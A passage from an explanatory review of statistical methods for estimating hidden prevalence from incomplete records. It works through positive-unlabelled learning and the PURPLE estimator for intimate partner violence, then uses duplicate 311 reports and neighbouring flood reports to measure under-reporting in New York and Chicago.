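| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 10,000 | 400 (4%) |

The totals are still identical, but the rows now differ between the groups. They are not enough to find the prevalence in either group, but under certain assumptions they can be used to find the ratio of the two prevalences.

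### Why features do not reveal the prevalence

If recording is random within each group, the recorded cases are representative of all cases in that group. In group A, 250 of the 400 recorded cases have the symptom, so about 62.5 per cent of all A's cases do. The assessor still has to work out how many of the people without a record are cases.

The data cannot settle this. Take A's 800 true cases and imagine that the 400 hidden ones are healthy after all. The 400 remaining cases have the same mix of symptoms, and every count in the table stays the same. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general algebra. Let π be the prevalence, P the distribution of features among cases and N the distribution among non-cases. The whole population is then

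population = π × P + (1 − π) × N

For any fraction k below one, a prevalence of kπ produces the same population, provided that the non-cases have the distribution

N′ = [(1 − k)π × P + (1 − π) × N] ÷ (1 − kπ)

This is a blend of the real non-cases and the reclassified cases. The prevalence can't fall below the share already in the records. An analyst could also reclassify in the other direction, counting more and more of A's healthy people as cases and keeping 62.5 per cent of them symptomatic, until nobody with the symptom was left among the non-cases. That happens at 4,000 cases, or a prevalence of 40 per cent.

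To get a single number, analysts have to make an assumption that rules out such blends. The strongest of the usual assumptions, in Bekker and Davis's ranking, is that cases and non-cases never have the same features, so the features fully determine who is a case. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that this fails whenever the features contain too little information to determine the outcome.

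A weaker assumption is that everyone with certain feature values, called an anchor set, is a case. Suppose 100 people in A had a test result that only cases can get, and 50 of them had a diagnosis. The recording rate would be a half, and A's prevalence would be 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 per cent. The weakest assumption is irreducibility, which requires only that the distribution of non-cases is not a mixture that includes the distribution of cases.

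Assuming irreducibility amounts to choosing the highest prevalence that fits the records. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes it as a preference for the solution that makes cases and non-cases as different as possible. In A, this solution gives a prevalence of 40 per cent, five times the true figure. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains that the assumption fails when everyone, whatever their features, has at least some minimum chance of being a non-case. In the example, 80 per cent of people with the symptom don't have the condition.

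Many medical conditions are like this. Pregnancy complications, for instance, are more common among victims of intimate partner violence but have many other causes. Much of the research on positive-unlabelled data avoids the difficulty by treating prevalence as an input. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare many of these algorithms and call the need to know prevalence an "intrinsic and common issue" that they leave aside.

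Assuming irreducibility gives a prevalence of 80 per cent in B, which is also five times too high. Both estimates are too high by the same factor because the highest risk at any feature value is 20 per cent in both groups. The errors therefore cancel when one estimate is divided by the other, and the resulting ratio of 2 is correct.

### How PURPLE finds the ratio

Shanmugam and Pierson built a method on this idea and called it PURPLE, for Positive Unlabeled Relative Prevalence Estimator. The latest account is by Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, published in 2024. PURPLE requires no anchor set and no separation between cases and non-cases. It relies on three other assumptions:

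- **No false records:** everyone recorded as a case is one.
- **Random recording within groups:** the recording rate may differ between groups, but not within one.
- **Equal risk at equal features:** people with the same features are equally likely to be cases, whatever their group. Computer scientists call this covariate shift.

The derivation starts from an equation that is always true. Write x for a person's features and g for their group:

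p(recorded | x, g) = p(case | x, g) × p(recorded | case, x, g) + p(non-case | x, g) × p(recorded | non-case, x, g)

If there are no false records, the second product is zero. Random recording within groups turns p(recorded | case, x, g) into a single number for each group, the recording rate c_g. Equal risk at equal features turns p(case | x, g) into p(case | x). What remains is

p(recorded | x, g) = p(case | x) × c_g

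In the example, 10 per cent of people with the symptom in A have a record, compared with 5 per cent in B. People with the symptom are equally likely to have the condition in both groups, so a case in B must be half as likely to be recorded as a case in A. The rates among people without the symptom, 2 per cent in A and 1 per cent in B, give the same ratio. Since 4 per cent of each group has a record, the condition is twice as common in B.

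Medical records contain thousands of features, so Shanmugam and colleagues fit a model instead of dividing by hand. The model multiplies a logistic regression for the risk by a constant recording rate for each group, and they fit both parts together to predict who has a diagnosis. The equation doesn't determine the scale of either part, because doubling every risk and halving both recording rates would leave the predictions unchanged.

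For the ratio, this doesn't matter. A group's prevalence is the average risk of its members. If every estimated risk is β times the true one, then

relative prevalence = Σ β p(case | x) p(x | B) ÷ Σ β p(case | x) p(x | A)

where the sums run over all feature values. The unknown β appears above and below the line, and cancels. An assessor who wrongly assumes that A's records are complete gets risks of 10 and 2 per cent, and so a prevalence of 4 per cent in A and 8 per cent in B. One who assumes that the records in A contain 40 per cent of cases gets 10 and 20 per cent. Both get a ratio of 2.

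For a fairness assessment, this is enough to show that the screening tool's precision is twice as high in B as in A. It does not give the levels. Combined with the limits from the tool's flags, the ratio leaves A's prevalence anywhere from 4 to 10 per cent, so precision could be 20 per cent in A and 40 in B, or 50 and 100. The false positive rate is lower in B throughout this range, but the gap could be under 3 percentage points or more than 8. (An assessor with one reliable outside prevalence could fix all of these levels.)

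PURPLE assumes that people with the same features have the same risk, so it can find a higher prevalence in one group only if that group's members have riskier features. Without the symptom column, it could not distinguish A from B and would give a ratio of 1. Its assumption would then amount to assuming equal incidence, which has the weakness already discussed. The groups must also overlap in their features. If nobody in A and everybody in B had the symptom, the assessor would have no comparable people to use in estimating the recording ratio.

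### Tests on simulated conditions

Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on artificial data, where the true ratio between groups was known. They simulated 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in another, each with five numerical features whose averages differed between groups. Risk followed a logistic curve, and each group had its own recording rate. They compared PURPLE with four earlier methods, one of which treated everyone without a record as healthy. They then made an easier version of the data by setting every risk to 0 or 100 per cent and removing the 40 per cent of people nearest the boundary between the two. PURPLE was the only method that recovered the true ratio in both versions.

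The next tests used real patients with simulated conditions. The researchers took about 450,000 visits to a Boston-area hospital between 2008 and 2018, chose sets of suspicious diagnosis codes, and made a patient's risk depend on how many of those codes the patient had. One set contained common codes, another contained codes that were rarer among black patients, and the other two imitated endometriosis and intimate partner violence. PURPLE stayed accurate, but some of the earlier methods gave ratios more than four times the true one, and each earlier method overestimated at some recording rates and underestimated at others.

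These are good results, but the simulations suited the method. All three assumptions held by design, and risk followed a logistic curve, the kind PURPLE fits. The hospital simulations also did not test large disparities, since the true ratio of prevalence between black and white patients ranged only from 0.62 to 1.08.

Shanmugam and colleagues also broke two of the assumptions on purpose. When they made up to 20 per cent of the recorded cases false, the estimates became somewhat worse. When they made recording depend on one of the features, the errors were small but grew as the dependence got stronger.

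### Estimates for intimate partner violence

The researchers then applied PURPLE to emergency department visits by women over 18. They used 15.4 million visits from a 2019 national sample and 293,297 visits to one Boston hospital. The features were other diagnosis codes, almost 20,000 of them in the national data. Each figure below is the prevalence in one group divided by the prevalence in its comparison group, with the standard deviation across five random splits of the data.

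| Group | National sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| On Medicare, public insurance mainly for people over 65 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| White | 0.82 ± 0.02 | Too noisy to tell |
| Legally unmarried | No data | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| In central counties of large cities | 1.18 ± 0.02 | No data |
| In the poorest quarter of postcodes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | No data |
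| In the richest quarter of postcodes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | No data |

Nobody knows the true ratios for partner violence, so the researchers judged the estimates by their plausibility. Earlier studies consistently find that partner violence is less common at higher incomes. Recorded diagnoses show no steady trend with income, but PURPLE's estimates fall as income rises. The difference suggests that clinicians miss more cases among poorer women. Agreement with the earlier studies is only modest support for PURPLE's estimates, since many other corrections could also produce a downward trend.

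The two datasets agree less strongly than the table suggests. The Boston insurance data cover only people on Medicaid or Medicare, so one of the two insurance figures is the reciprocal of the other (1 ÷ 2.65 is 0.38). In the national sample, each insurance group is compared with everyone else. The assumption that people with the same features have the same risk is also doubtful for the Medicare figures. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of partner violence, given the same symptoms, depends on age, and most people on Medicare are old.

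The standard deviations are small because the samples are large. They show how much the estimate changes when the model is fitted to a different part of the data, but not how wrong the estimate would be if an assumption failed. The results also apply only to women who go to an emergency department, so a group that avoids hospitals could have a high prevalence that never appears in the data.

### What the two checks can detect

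Shanmugam and colleagues recommend two checks before anyone trusts an estimate, and their data on partner violence passed both.

One check compares PURPLE with an unrestricted model, which lets the effect of a symptom differ between groups. Under the three assumptions, the ratio of recorded rates between the groups must be the same at every feature value, as it is in the example (5 ÷ 10 and 1 ÷ 2). If the unrestricted model predicts diagnoses better among patients whom the researchers held back from the fitting, at least one assumption is false. For example, if 2 per cent of people without the symptom in B had a record instead of 1 per cent, the ratio would be a half among people with the symptom and one among people without it, and PURPLE could not fit both.

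The other check is calibration by group. When the model gives patients a 5 per cent chance of a recorded diagnosis, about 5 per cent of those patients in each group should have one.

Both checks use recorded diagnoses, because only those can be observed. *Estimating Expected Calibration Error for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* notes that ordinary measures of calibration for the condition itself need the true outcomes. An assessor therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one, which reveals little. Suppose that people in B have half the risk of people in A with the same features, so that 10 per cent of those in B with the symptom have the condition and 2 per cent of those without it do. If half of B's cases are recorded, as in A, the records will show diagnoses for 5 and 1 per cent, exactly as in the table. PURPLE fits these numbers perfectly but estimates that the condition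 is twice as common in B, when prevalence is actually 8 per cent in both groups.

Shanmugam and colleagues say openly that no check can rule out every such error.

### When the estimate is a lower bound

PURPLE assumes that people with the same features have the same risk in both groups. Its developers argue that one plausible violation of this assumption does limited harm. Suppose the group with the higher prevalence also has a higher risk at every set of features, by a constant factor α. For example, if a woman and a man arrive at a hospital with the same injuries, partner violence is the likelier explanation for the woman's. PURPLE attributes the factor α to a difference in recording rates. Its estimated prevalence ratio is therefore the true ratio divided by α, which is a lower bound on the true ratio.

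In the running example, the risks in B could be 40 and 8 per cent, twice those in A, with one case in eight recorded. The records would again be the same, but the condition would be four times as common in B. PURPLE's estimate of 2 would have the right direction but understate the disparity.

From this, Shanmugam and colleagues conclude that if PURPLE finds that a group suffers disproportionately, then the group really does. This goes further than the proof, which starts with the group whose prevalence is truly higher. An assessor doesn't know which group that is.

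Suppose the records in B are complete, so the risks are 5 and 1 per cent and prevalence is 4 per cent. Suppose also that people in A have three times the risk at the same features, 15 and 3 per cent, and that two-thirds of A's cases have a record. Prevalence in A is then 6 per cent. The group with the higher prevalence has the higher risk at every feature value, as the argument requires, and the records match those in the table. PURPLE's estimate of prevalence in A relative to B is 0.5. This is below the true ratio of 1.5, but an assessor would read it as evidence that B is worse affected.

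The estimate puts the two groups in the wrong order whenever α is larger than the true ratio. The direction of a large estimate, such as the 2.44 for Medicaid, is therefore more trustworthy than that of a small one, such as the 1.16 for poor postcodes.

### When recording depends on features

Medical conditions are probably not recorded at random within groups, so some researchers use a looser assumption that lets the chance of a condition being recorded depend on a person's features. Computer scientists call this "selected at random", which is confusing because the selection is not random in the everyday sense.

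The looser assumption is more realistic, but it removes the result that PURPLE relies on. All three rows below produce the records of the running example, with B's recording rates always half of A's:

| Risk with and without the symptom | Recording rate in A with and without it | Prevalence in A and B | Relative prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | 50% and 50% | 8% and 16% | 2.0 |
| 20% and 8% | 50% and 25% | 11% and 17% | 1.5 |
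| 20% and 20% | 50% and 10% | 20% and 20% | 1.0 |

In the last row, the symptom is unrelated to the condition and only makes doctors more likely to notice the condition. People with the same features have equal risk in every row, and the data would pass both of PURPLE's checks, yet the disparity shrinks from double to nothing. The small errors in Shanmugam and colleagues' simulations therefore reflect the amount of dependence they simulated and don't guarantee small errors in other data.

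Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, explain the problem in general terms. When recording depends on features, an analyst can rescale risk and recording probability, as in PURPLE, or even swap the two, and the model fits just as well.

Their simulations show how much this can worsen predictions. In the main one, 4,000 artificial patients had four features, two of which determined who had the condition and two of which determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. Half the patients had the condition, and half of those were undiagnosed. A model that allowed every feature to affect both risk and diagnosis had an average AUC of 0.57 for ranking cases above non-cases, hardly better than guessing. When the researchers specified which features affected diagnosis, the same model scored 0.90, as good as a model trained on the true outcomes. In a variation where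 diagnosis didn't depend on the features at all, the unrestricted model scored 0.24. It ranked patients roughly backwards because the part meant to model diagnosis had learned the risk instead.

The answer depended on knowing how records come about. PURPLE similarly assumes that group membership affects recording but not risk, and that the other features affect risk but not recording. The third row of the table violates this assumption, but no one could tell from the data.

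*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a test of whether cases are recorded at random. The test ranks the people without a record by how much they resemble recorded cases, then adds enough of the top-ranked people to the recorded cases to reach the known number of cases. It then checks whether the recorded cases look like a random draw from this enlarged set. In the paper's experiments, the test detected various kinds of uneven recording and mostly kept false alarms under control.

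However, the test requires the prevalence, which the assessor does not know. It can also fail when cases and non-cases overlap. In group A, with the correct prevalence of 8 per cent, the test would add 400 people to the 400 recorded cases, and all of them would have the symptom. About 81 per cent of the enlarged set would then be symptomatic, compared with 62.5 per cent of the recorded cases. The test would therefore reject random recording, even though recording in A is random.

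Other researchers replace random recording with a more specific assumption. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, study conditions under which the recording probabilities can be recovered. Under one of them, the chance that a case is recorded is proportional to the person's risk, so doctors miss fewer cases among people at higher risk. In the running example, people with the symptom have a record five times as often as people without it. If recording is proportional to risk, the records reflect risk squared, so people with the symptom are only √5, or about 2.2, times as likely to have the condition. The condition would then be about 1.5 times as common in B. The assessor could not use the records to choose between this answer and PURPLE's 2. Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled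 data via threshold calibration*, offer an assumption that includes several of the common ones as special cases, but it is still an assumption about how people get into the records.

An assessor who knew the recording probabilities could easily correct the counts. A recorded case that had a 25 per cent chance of being recorded would count as four cases. In the middle row of the table, A's 250 recorded cases with the symptom count twice and the 150 without it count four times, which gives the correct total of 1,100. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind to train classifiers. It assumes that the prevalence is known and shows that estimates of the recording probabilities cannot be completely free of bias. Errors do the most harm when an estimated probability is close to zero, because the weight is then very large. The weights raised a basic method's accuracy from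 85 to 92 per cent on handwritten digits, but only from 63 to 65 per cent on data from patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease.

Extra information about the recorded cases can help. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that some organisations already produce, such as a radiologist's rating of how likely a scan is to show cancer. If experts put the risk of patients with the symptom at 20 per cent, and 10 per cent of such patients in A have a record, the recording rate must be a half. The paper aims to rank people correctly, so the scores need only be in the right order. Comparing prevalence also requires the risk values themselves to be accurate. If the experts underestimate risk in one group, the estimated prevalence there will be too low.

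Dates of diagnosis also provide information. Weng and Engelhard used them with the health records of 33,137 children, 1.28 per cent of whom had an autism diagnosis by the end of the study period. A computer had summarised each child's medical history before the age of two as 256 numbers with no obvious meaning, so nobody could say which features affected whether a diagnosis was recorded. A flexible model that used the time until diagnosis made the best predictions.

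New diagnoses eventually become rare, so researchers who follow a group for long enough can treat people who still have no diagnosis as non-cases. Weng and Engelhard did this for children they could follow past age nine, although they note that doctors diagnose autism well into adulthood. Long follow-up captures late diagnoses, but it cannot distinguish people without the condition from people who have it but never get a diagnosis. If these undiagnosed cases are more common in one group, that group's prevalence will look too low however long the study lasts.

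## Can repeated or neighbouring reports separate what happened from what was reported?

Residents' reports to a city don't show which problems went unreported, but they contain information that medical records usually lack. Several people may report the same pothole, and every report has a location. Liu and colleagues use duplicate reports to estimate how quickly residents report a problem. Agostini and colleagues use location to estimate where problems occurred that nobody reported.

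### How duplicates reveal the reporting rate

Liu and colleagues model an incident, such as a branch that breaks and hangs over a street, from when it starts until the city deals with it or stops logging reports about it. Nobody records when the branch breaks. During that period, passers-by report it at random moments, at an average rate of λ reports a day. They model the reports as a Poisson process, so the chance of a report in the next hour is always the same, however long the branch has hung there and however many people have called. The average wait for the first report is therefore 1/λ days.

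Counting incidents cannot reveal λ. If every incident stays open to reports for T days, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − e^(−λT), so

recorded incidents = true incidents × (1 − e^(−λT))

This is the equation r = πc again, with the recording rate c written out. Suppose incidents last 10 days. Neighbourhood A has 1,000 incidents a year, and residents report each one at a rate of 0.2 a day. Neighbourhood B has 2,200, and residents report each one at a rate of 0.05 a day. The city's files will contain about 865 incidents from each neighbourhood.

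Duplicate reports would distinguish the two neighbourhoods. Once a first report proves that an incident exists, the city can count further reports of it, which arrive at 0.2 a day in A and 0.05 a day in B. Because the rate in a Poisson process is constant, the unmeasured rate before the first report equals the rate after it. The idea comes from ecology, where repeated sightings of known species help researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen.

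The estimate is a simple division:

reporting rate = reports after the first ÷ total time observed after the first report

Suppose a city has files on ten hanging branches and observed each for four days after its first report, which makes 40 incident-days. If 8 further reports came in, the reporting rate is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2 a day, and the average delay before a first report is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days. The ten first reports must be excluded because every incident in the files has one by definition. Including them would give a rate of 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45 a day and a delay of about two days.

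Liu and colleagues prove that this works if the observation window meets certain conditions:

- **Start:** the window opens at the first report or later, and its start does not depend on λ or on any report after the first.
- **End:** the window closes before the incident is over. Its end may depend on the reports received so far, but not on later reports, on when the window opened, or on λ in any other way.

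A city can therefore send inspectors sooner to a branch that many people have called about, and close the window when they arrive, without biasing the estimate. But a window that closed just before the second report would always contain zero further reports, whatever the true rate. Closing it at the last report biases the estimate upward, though less obviously, because it leaves out the time afterwards when no one called. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, where the true rate was 2, windows that closed at the last report gave estimates of about 8.6 or more, while windows that met the conditions gave about 2.0.

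The method estimates the reporting delay, but estimating the number of missing incidents also requires knowing how long incidents last. The share of incidents that people ever report depends on this duration, T, as well as on the reporting rate, λ, and nobody observes T for unreported incidents. In the example, B has 2.2 times as many incidents as A if incidents last 10 days. If they last 30 days, the same files and reporting rates imply about 870 incidents in A and 1,110 in B, or only 1.3 times as many.

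### Street trees in New York and potholes in Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The city's parks department links duplicates only for incidents it has inspected, so the researchers had to drop requests about uninspected incidents. They also removed repeat requests from the same person, which they identified by matching names, phone numbers and email addresses. That left 81,638 incidents. Each window ran until an inspection, a work order or the hundredth day, whichever came first.

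Most combinations of problem and place have too few incidents to calculate a separate reporting rate, so the researchers fitted a regression in which the rate depends on the kind of problem, the tree's condition, an inspector's risk score and the location. The regression also allows for incidents that can produce only one report, such as when someone requests pruning that matters to nobody else or officials mark a site to show that they know about it. The researchers estimated that 66 per cent of incidents were of this kind.

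Residents reported dangerous problems much faster than minor ones. For a serious hazard, the estimated average delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is hard to notice, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Differences between smaller areas were larger, with reporting rates in downtown Manhattan about three times those in Queens. Across tracts, the number of recorded incidents per tree had a slightly negative relationship with the estimated reporting rate, so an analyst who used incidents per tree to measure willingness to report would have ranked the tracts very differently.

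These delays matter for judging the city's own conduct. Among the highest-risk incidents, the typical time from occurrence to repair was within 2 days in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens, and the wait for a first report was a substantial part of that time. An audit that measured time only from the first report would miss this wait.

In New York, reporting was faster in tracts with more people per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents, and slower in tracts with more black residents. Each association is small. A tract one standard deviation above average in its share of white residents had a reporting rate about 6 per cent higher.

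The Chicago data contained 949,352 requests about matters such as potholes, street lights and open fire hydrants, from March 2019 to July 2022. As in New York, reporting was faster in dense areas and slower in areas with more black residents. Unlike in New York, it was also slower where incomes, house values and the share of college graduates were higher. The share of white residents made no difference. Liu and colleagues' description of the two cities as largely consistent is fair for urgency and for the existence of large local differences, but not for income or education. An assessor should therefore not apply New York's correction to another city.

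### How firm is the gap between boroughs?

The estimated gap between Manhattan and Queens depends heavily on how the regression treats incidents without duplicates. The ratios below follow from coefficients that Liu and colleagues publish.

| Version of the regression | Reporting rate in Manhattan ÷ rate in Queens |
|---|---|
| Main version, windows of up to 100 days | 2.0 |
| Windows of up to 30 days | 1.7 |
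| Windows of up to 200 days | 2.1 |
| Stricter removal of repeat callers | 2.0 |
| Public data for 2015–2022, repeat callers left in | 3.2 |
| No allowance for incidents that can produce only one report | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the results in the last row as similar to their main ones, which is true for the kinds of problem but not for these two boroughs. Without the allowance, the estimated delay for a serious hazard is about 12 days in both boroughs.

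In the worked case, the allowance can halve the estimated delay. Suppose half of the 40 incident-days belong to branches that could never have produced a second report. The other branches then produced 8 reports in 20 days, so the rate is 0.4 a day and the delay is 2.5 days instead of 5. The data don't show which incidents could not produce a second report and which merely happened not to. The main version also assumes that the share of incidents that could not produce one is the same across the city. If that share is higher in one borough, the comparison of delays will be wrong.

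The version with the allowance better fits the large number of incidents without duplicates. Some outside evidence from storms also supports it.

### Checking the delays against storms

When a storm brings down trees, researchers know roughly when the damage happened. Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York around noon on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues took incidents first reported within ten days, measured the time from noon to the first report, and compared it with the delay predicted by their model, which they had fitted to earlier data.

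Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 and were close in size. For single incidents the correlation was 0.20, and after Tropical Storm Ida in 2021 it was 0.13. A low correlation for single incidents is not very surprising, because waiting times in a Poisson process vary widely even when the estimated rate is exactly right.

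This correlation is evidence that the method measures delay, but it is weaker evidence about fairness. Few methods for hidden outcomes have comparable evidence. The groups differ in the kind of damage as well as the neighbourhood, so the correlation could be high even if the estimated differences between neighbourhoods were wrong. The ten-day limit also kept predicted averages from exceeding five days, which left less room for disagreement.

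Liu and colleagues also predicted the time between first and second reports in later data, with a correlation of 0.21 for single incidents. Tracts whose social make-up predicted fast reporting tended to have higher voter turnout, with a correlation of 0.33, which suggests that the estimates reflect something about civic participation.

### When one report affects the next

The method works only if people report independently of one another. If half of the 8 further reports came from neighbours whom the first caller had urged to ring, the independent rate would be 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 a day, and the true delay would be 10 days instead of the estimated 5. A report can also deter later ones, because someone who sees that the city has marked a branch may not bother to call. The estimated delay is then too long. Either effect distorts a comparison between neighbourhoods if it is stronger in one of them,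 for instance where residents share a busy message group.

Changing reporting rates cause a related error. People may ignore a leaning tree for weeks, then report it several times once it looks dangerous. The reporting rate is then much higher after the first report than before it, so the estimated delay is too short. Liu and colleagues found that successive reports about an incident came at roughly even intervals, as a constant rate would produce, but those intervals all follow the first report. Only the storm check includes the time before it, and because storm damage is sudden, the check does not cover problems that develop slowly.

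Incidents that no one ever reports are harder to account for. Suppose half of the fallen branches lie on busy streets, where the reporting rate is 0.4 a day, and half lie in alleys where nobody calls. The files contain only the branches on busy streets, and if the data do not distinguish these streets from the alleys, the estimated reporting delay for the whole area is 2.5 days. A neighbourhood full of such alleys would look as well served as one without them.

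Problems inside buildings are particularly hard to handle because the people affected know each other. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to about 1.6 million complaints over heating and hot water in New York. They distinguish buildings where nobody calls from buildings where people call less than in buildings of similar size whose problems last about as long. For buildings where nobody calls, they assume that a building's age and structure affect whether its heating fails, and that the neighbourhood's social make-up affects whether residents report a failure. If each flat calls with probability p, the probability that at least one of u flats calls is 1 − (1 − p)^u. When p is 10 per cent, this probability is 34 per cent for a building with 4 flats and 88 per cent for one with 20.

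Boxer and colleagues found that unreported heating problems were less common in neighbourhoods with more black residents and more common in those with higher rents and higher voter turnout. For trees, black neighbourhoods reported more slowly, and neighbourhoods with higher turnout reported faster. The results may differ because tenants without heat behave differently from passers-by who see a broken branch. The assumption about buildings may also be wrong. If landlords neglect boilers more in black neighbourhoods, in buildings with the same recorded characteristics, the model will attribute the resulting extra reports to a greater willingness to call.

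### What flooded neighbours reveal

Agostini and colleagues ask where a storm caused floods that nobody reported. Duplicate reports cannot help where nobody filed a first report, so the researchers rely on floods being clustered. A census tract with no report probably flooded if all its neighbours did.

They assume a hidden map on which each tract is either flooded or dry. Given its neighbours, a tract's chance of flooding follows the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets:

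p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

S is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. θ₀ sets how common floods are overall, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. For the flood after Ida, Agostini and colleagues estimated θ₁ at 0.15. With that estimate, if θ₀ were −0.3, a tract with six neighbours would have a 77 per cent chance of flooding if all six had flooded, 35 per cent if three had, and 8 per cent if none had.

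A flooded tract produces a report with probability ψ, and a dry tract never does. One report is therefore proof of a flood. For a tract without a report, the chance of a flood is

p(1 − ψ) ÷ (p(1 − ψ) + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance of a flood in a tract, p, is 77 per cent before we know whether anyone reported one. If residents report 80 per cent of floods, the chance falls to 40 per cent when there is no report, but if they report only 20 per cent, it falls only to 73 per cent.

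Nobody knows the neighbours' true states or the values of θ₀, θ₁ and ψ, so a computer draws tens of thousands of complete maps and parameter values that fit the reports. The share of maps on which a tract is flooded is its estimated probability of having flooded. One version of the model uses the same ψ everywhere, while the other lets ψ depend on a tract's population, income, education, age, share of white residents and share of renters.

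Clustering helps separate flooding from reporting. If only a few tracts flood and all of them report it, the reports form solid blocks, but if many tracts flood and few report it, the same number of reports has gaps between them. This difference would not appear without clustering, so Agostini and colleagues built the expectation of a positive θ₁ into the model. The estimates also depend on the Ising formula being roughly right, because it determines how many gaps a given amount of flooding should leave.

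Agostini and colleagues tested the method on 500 sets of floods and reports that they simulated from the model itself on the real map of New York. The correlations between estimated and true parameters were all above 0.60, and were at least 0.91 for the effects of social characteristics on reporting. Among tracts without a report, the model ranked flooded tracts above dry ones with an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the version that assumed equal reporting. So when reporting is unequal, ignoring this makes the ranking much worse. But an AUC of 0.64 is still modest, given that the simulated data met all the model's assumptions.

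### The flood after Ida

Agostini and colleagues tested the model on real reports of street flooding from September 2021. They fitted it to roughly the first four hours of reports, which came from 177 of the 2,221 tracts. They then predicted which tracts reports would come from over the following week, when there were reports from 346 tracts.

| Method | AUC for predicting later reports |
|---|---|
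| Hidden map, reporting rates differ between tracts | 0.680 |
| Hidden map, same reporting rate everywhere | 0.682 |
| Share of neighbouring tracts with a report | 0.647 |
| Gaussian process, a standard way to smooth data over a map | 0.629 |

Modelling the floods separately from the reports improved the predictions. Letting reporting rates differ between tracts slightly reduced the average size of the errors but did not improve the ranking. This test can't show whether the differences in reporting are real, because Agostini and colleagues had no record of the true floods, and many floods that are rarely reported can produce the same reports as a few floods that are often reported.

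The choice clearly affected who would get help. The researchers calculated who would be served if the city inspected 100 of the tracts without a report, starting with those most likely to have flooded, though the city did not act on this calculation. When the model assumed equal reporting, the inspections favoured white and better-educated residents. When reporting rates could differ, the people served looked more like the population of all the tracts without a report. The same held for poverty and renting, and for most other numbers of inspections up to 200.

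Matching the population is a weak standard of fairness, however. Inspecting tracts at random would also match it, and the Gaussian process came close even though its predictions were the worst. If a storm floods poorer areas more often, a fair allocation should send them a larger share of inspectors than their share of the population. A better test would compare recall, the share of flooded tracts that were inspected, between groups, but that requires knowing which tracts flooded.

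Agostini and colleagues combined the results for Ida with those for two other storms, Henri in 2021 and Ophelia in 2023. On average, the estimated reporting rate was 24 per cent higher for white residents than for black residents, 18 per cent higher than for Hispanic residents and 12 per cent higher than for Asian residents. The three storms gave similar patterns, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but an error caused by the city's geography would also recur in every storm.

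The tract estimates of Agostini and colleagues correlate positively but weakly with those of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues estimate how fast people report a given damaged tree, while Agostini and colleagues estimate the chance that anyone reports flooding in a tract.

### Where the map misleads

The model assumes that all tracts with the same neighbours have the same risk of flooding, much as PURPLE assumes equal risk at equal features. Real risk can change sharply over a short distance, because one tract may lie in a hollow and the next on a hill. Suppose the model uses neighbouring tracts to estimate a 35 per cent chance of flooding for a set of low-lying tracts, but 70 per cent of those low-lying tracts flood and residents report half of the floods. Reports then come from 35 per cent of the low-lying tracts, the same share the model would predict if people reported every flood.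 It would therefore treat the tracts without a report as dry, although more than half of them flooded. If one group tends to live on low ground, the model will overestimate how readily that group reports floods and so underestimate the group's need for inspections.

Agostini and colleagues found a sign of this problem in their results. Residents of sparsely populated tracts appeared to report more, even though fewer people are there to notice a flood. This is probably because these tracts are larger and so have more streets that can flood. When the researchers replaced the tracts with similarly sized grid cells, the effect disappeared. Most of the other social differences had the same direction on the grid, but many were no longer statistically significant.

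The method also has difficulty with large areas where hardly anyone reports, which New York's racial segregation makes more likely. It relies on gaps among reports, and these areas have too few reports for gaps to be visible. The model can then use only what it has learned about similar residents elsewhere.

False reports are a bigger problem for the flood model than for the tree study. A single mistaken call makes the model treat a tract as certainly flooded and raises its estimates for neighbouring tracts. In the tree study, Liu and colleagues had inspectors' findings for each incident. They cite evidence that mistaken or exaggerated reports occur and vary between areas.

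Reports that deter others in the same tract do not affect the flood model, because it uses only whether a tract has any report. Reports that prompt others nearby can bias it, however. If local news coverage leads people in adjoining tracts to call about floods they would otherwise have ignored, the reports will cluster more than the floods do, and the model will overestimate flooding in that area.

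Information from outside the reporting system could correct some of these errors. Agostini and colleagues suggest using flood sensors. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) combines residents' reports with government inspection ratings.

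## Can several imperfect records of the same outcome replace the truth?

Two organisations sometimes keep separate lists of the same kind of case, such as a hospital's list of patients it has diagnosed with a condition and a charity's list of people with that condition whom it has helped. Neither list is complete, but their overlap contains information about the cases missing from both.

### Estimating a total from two lists

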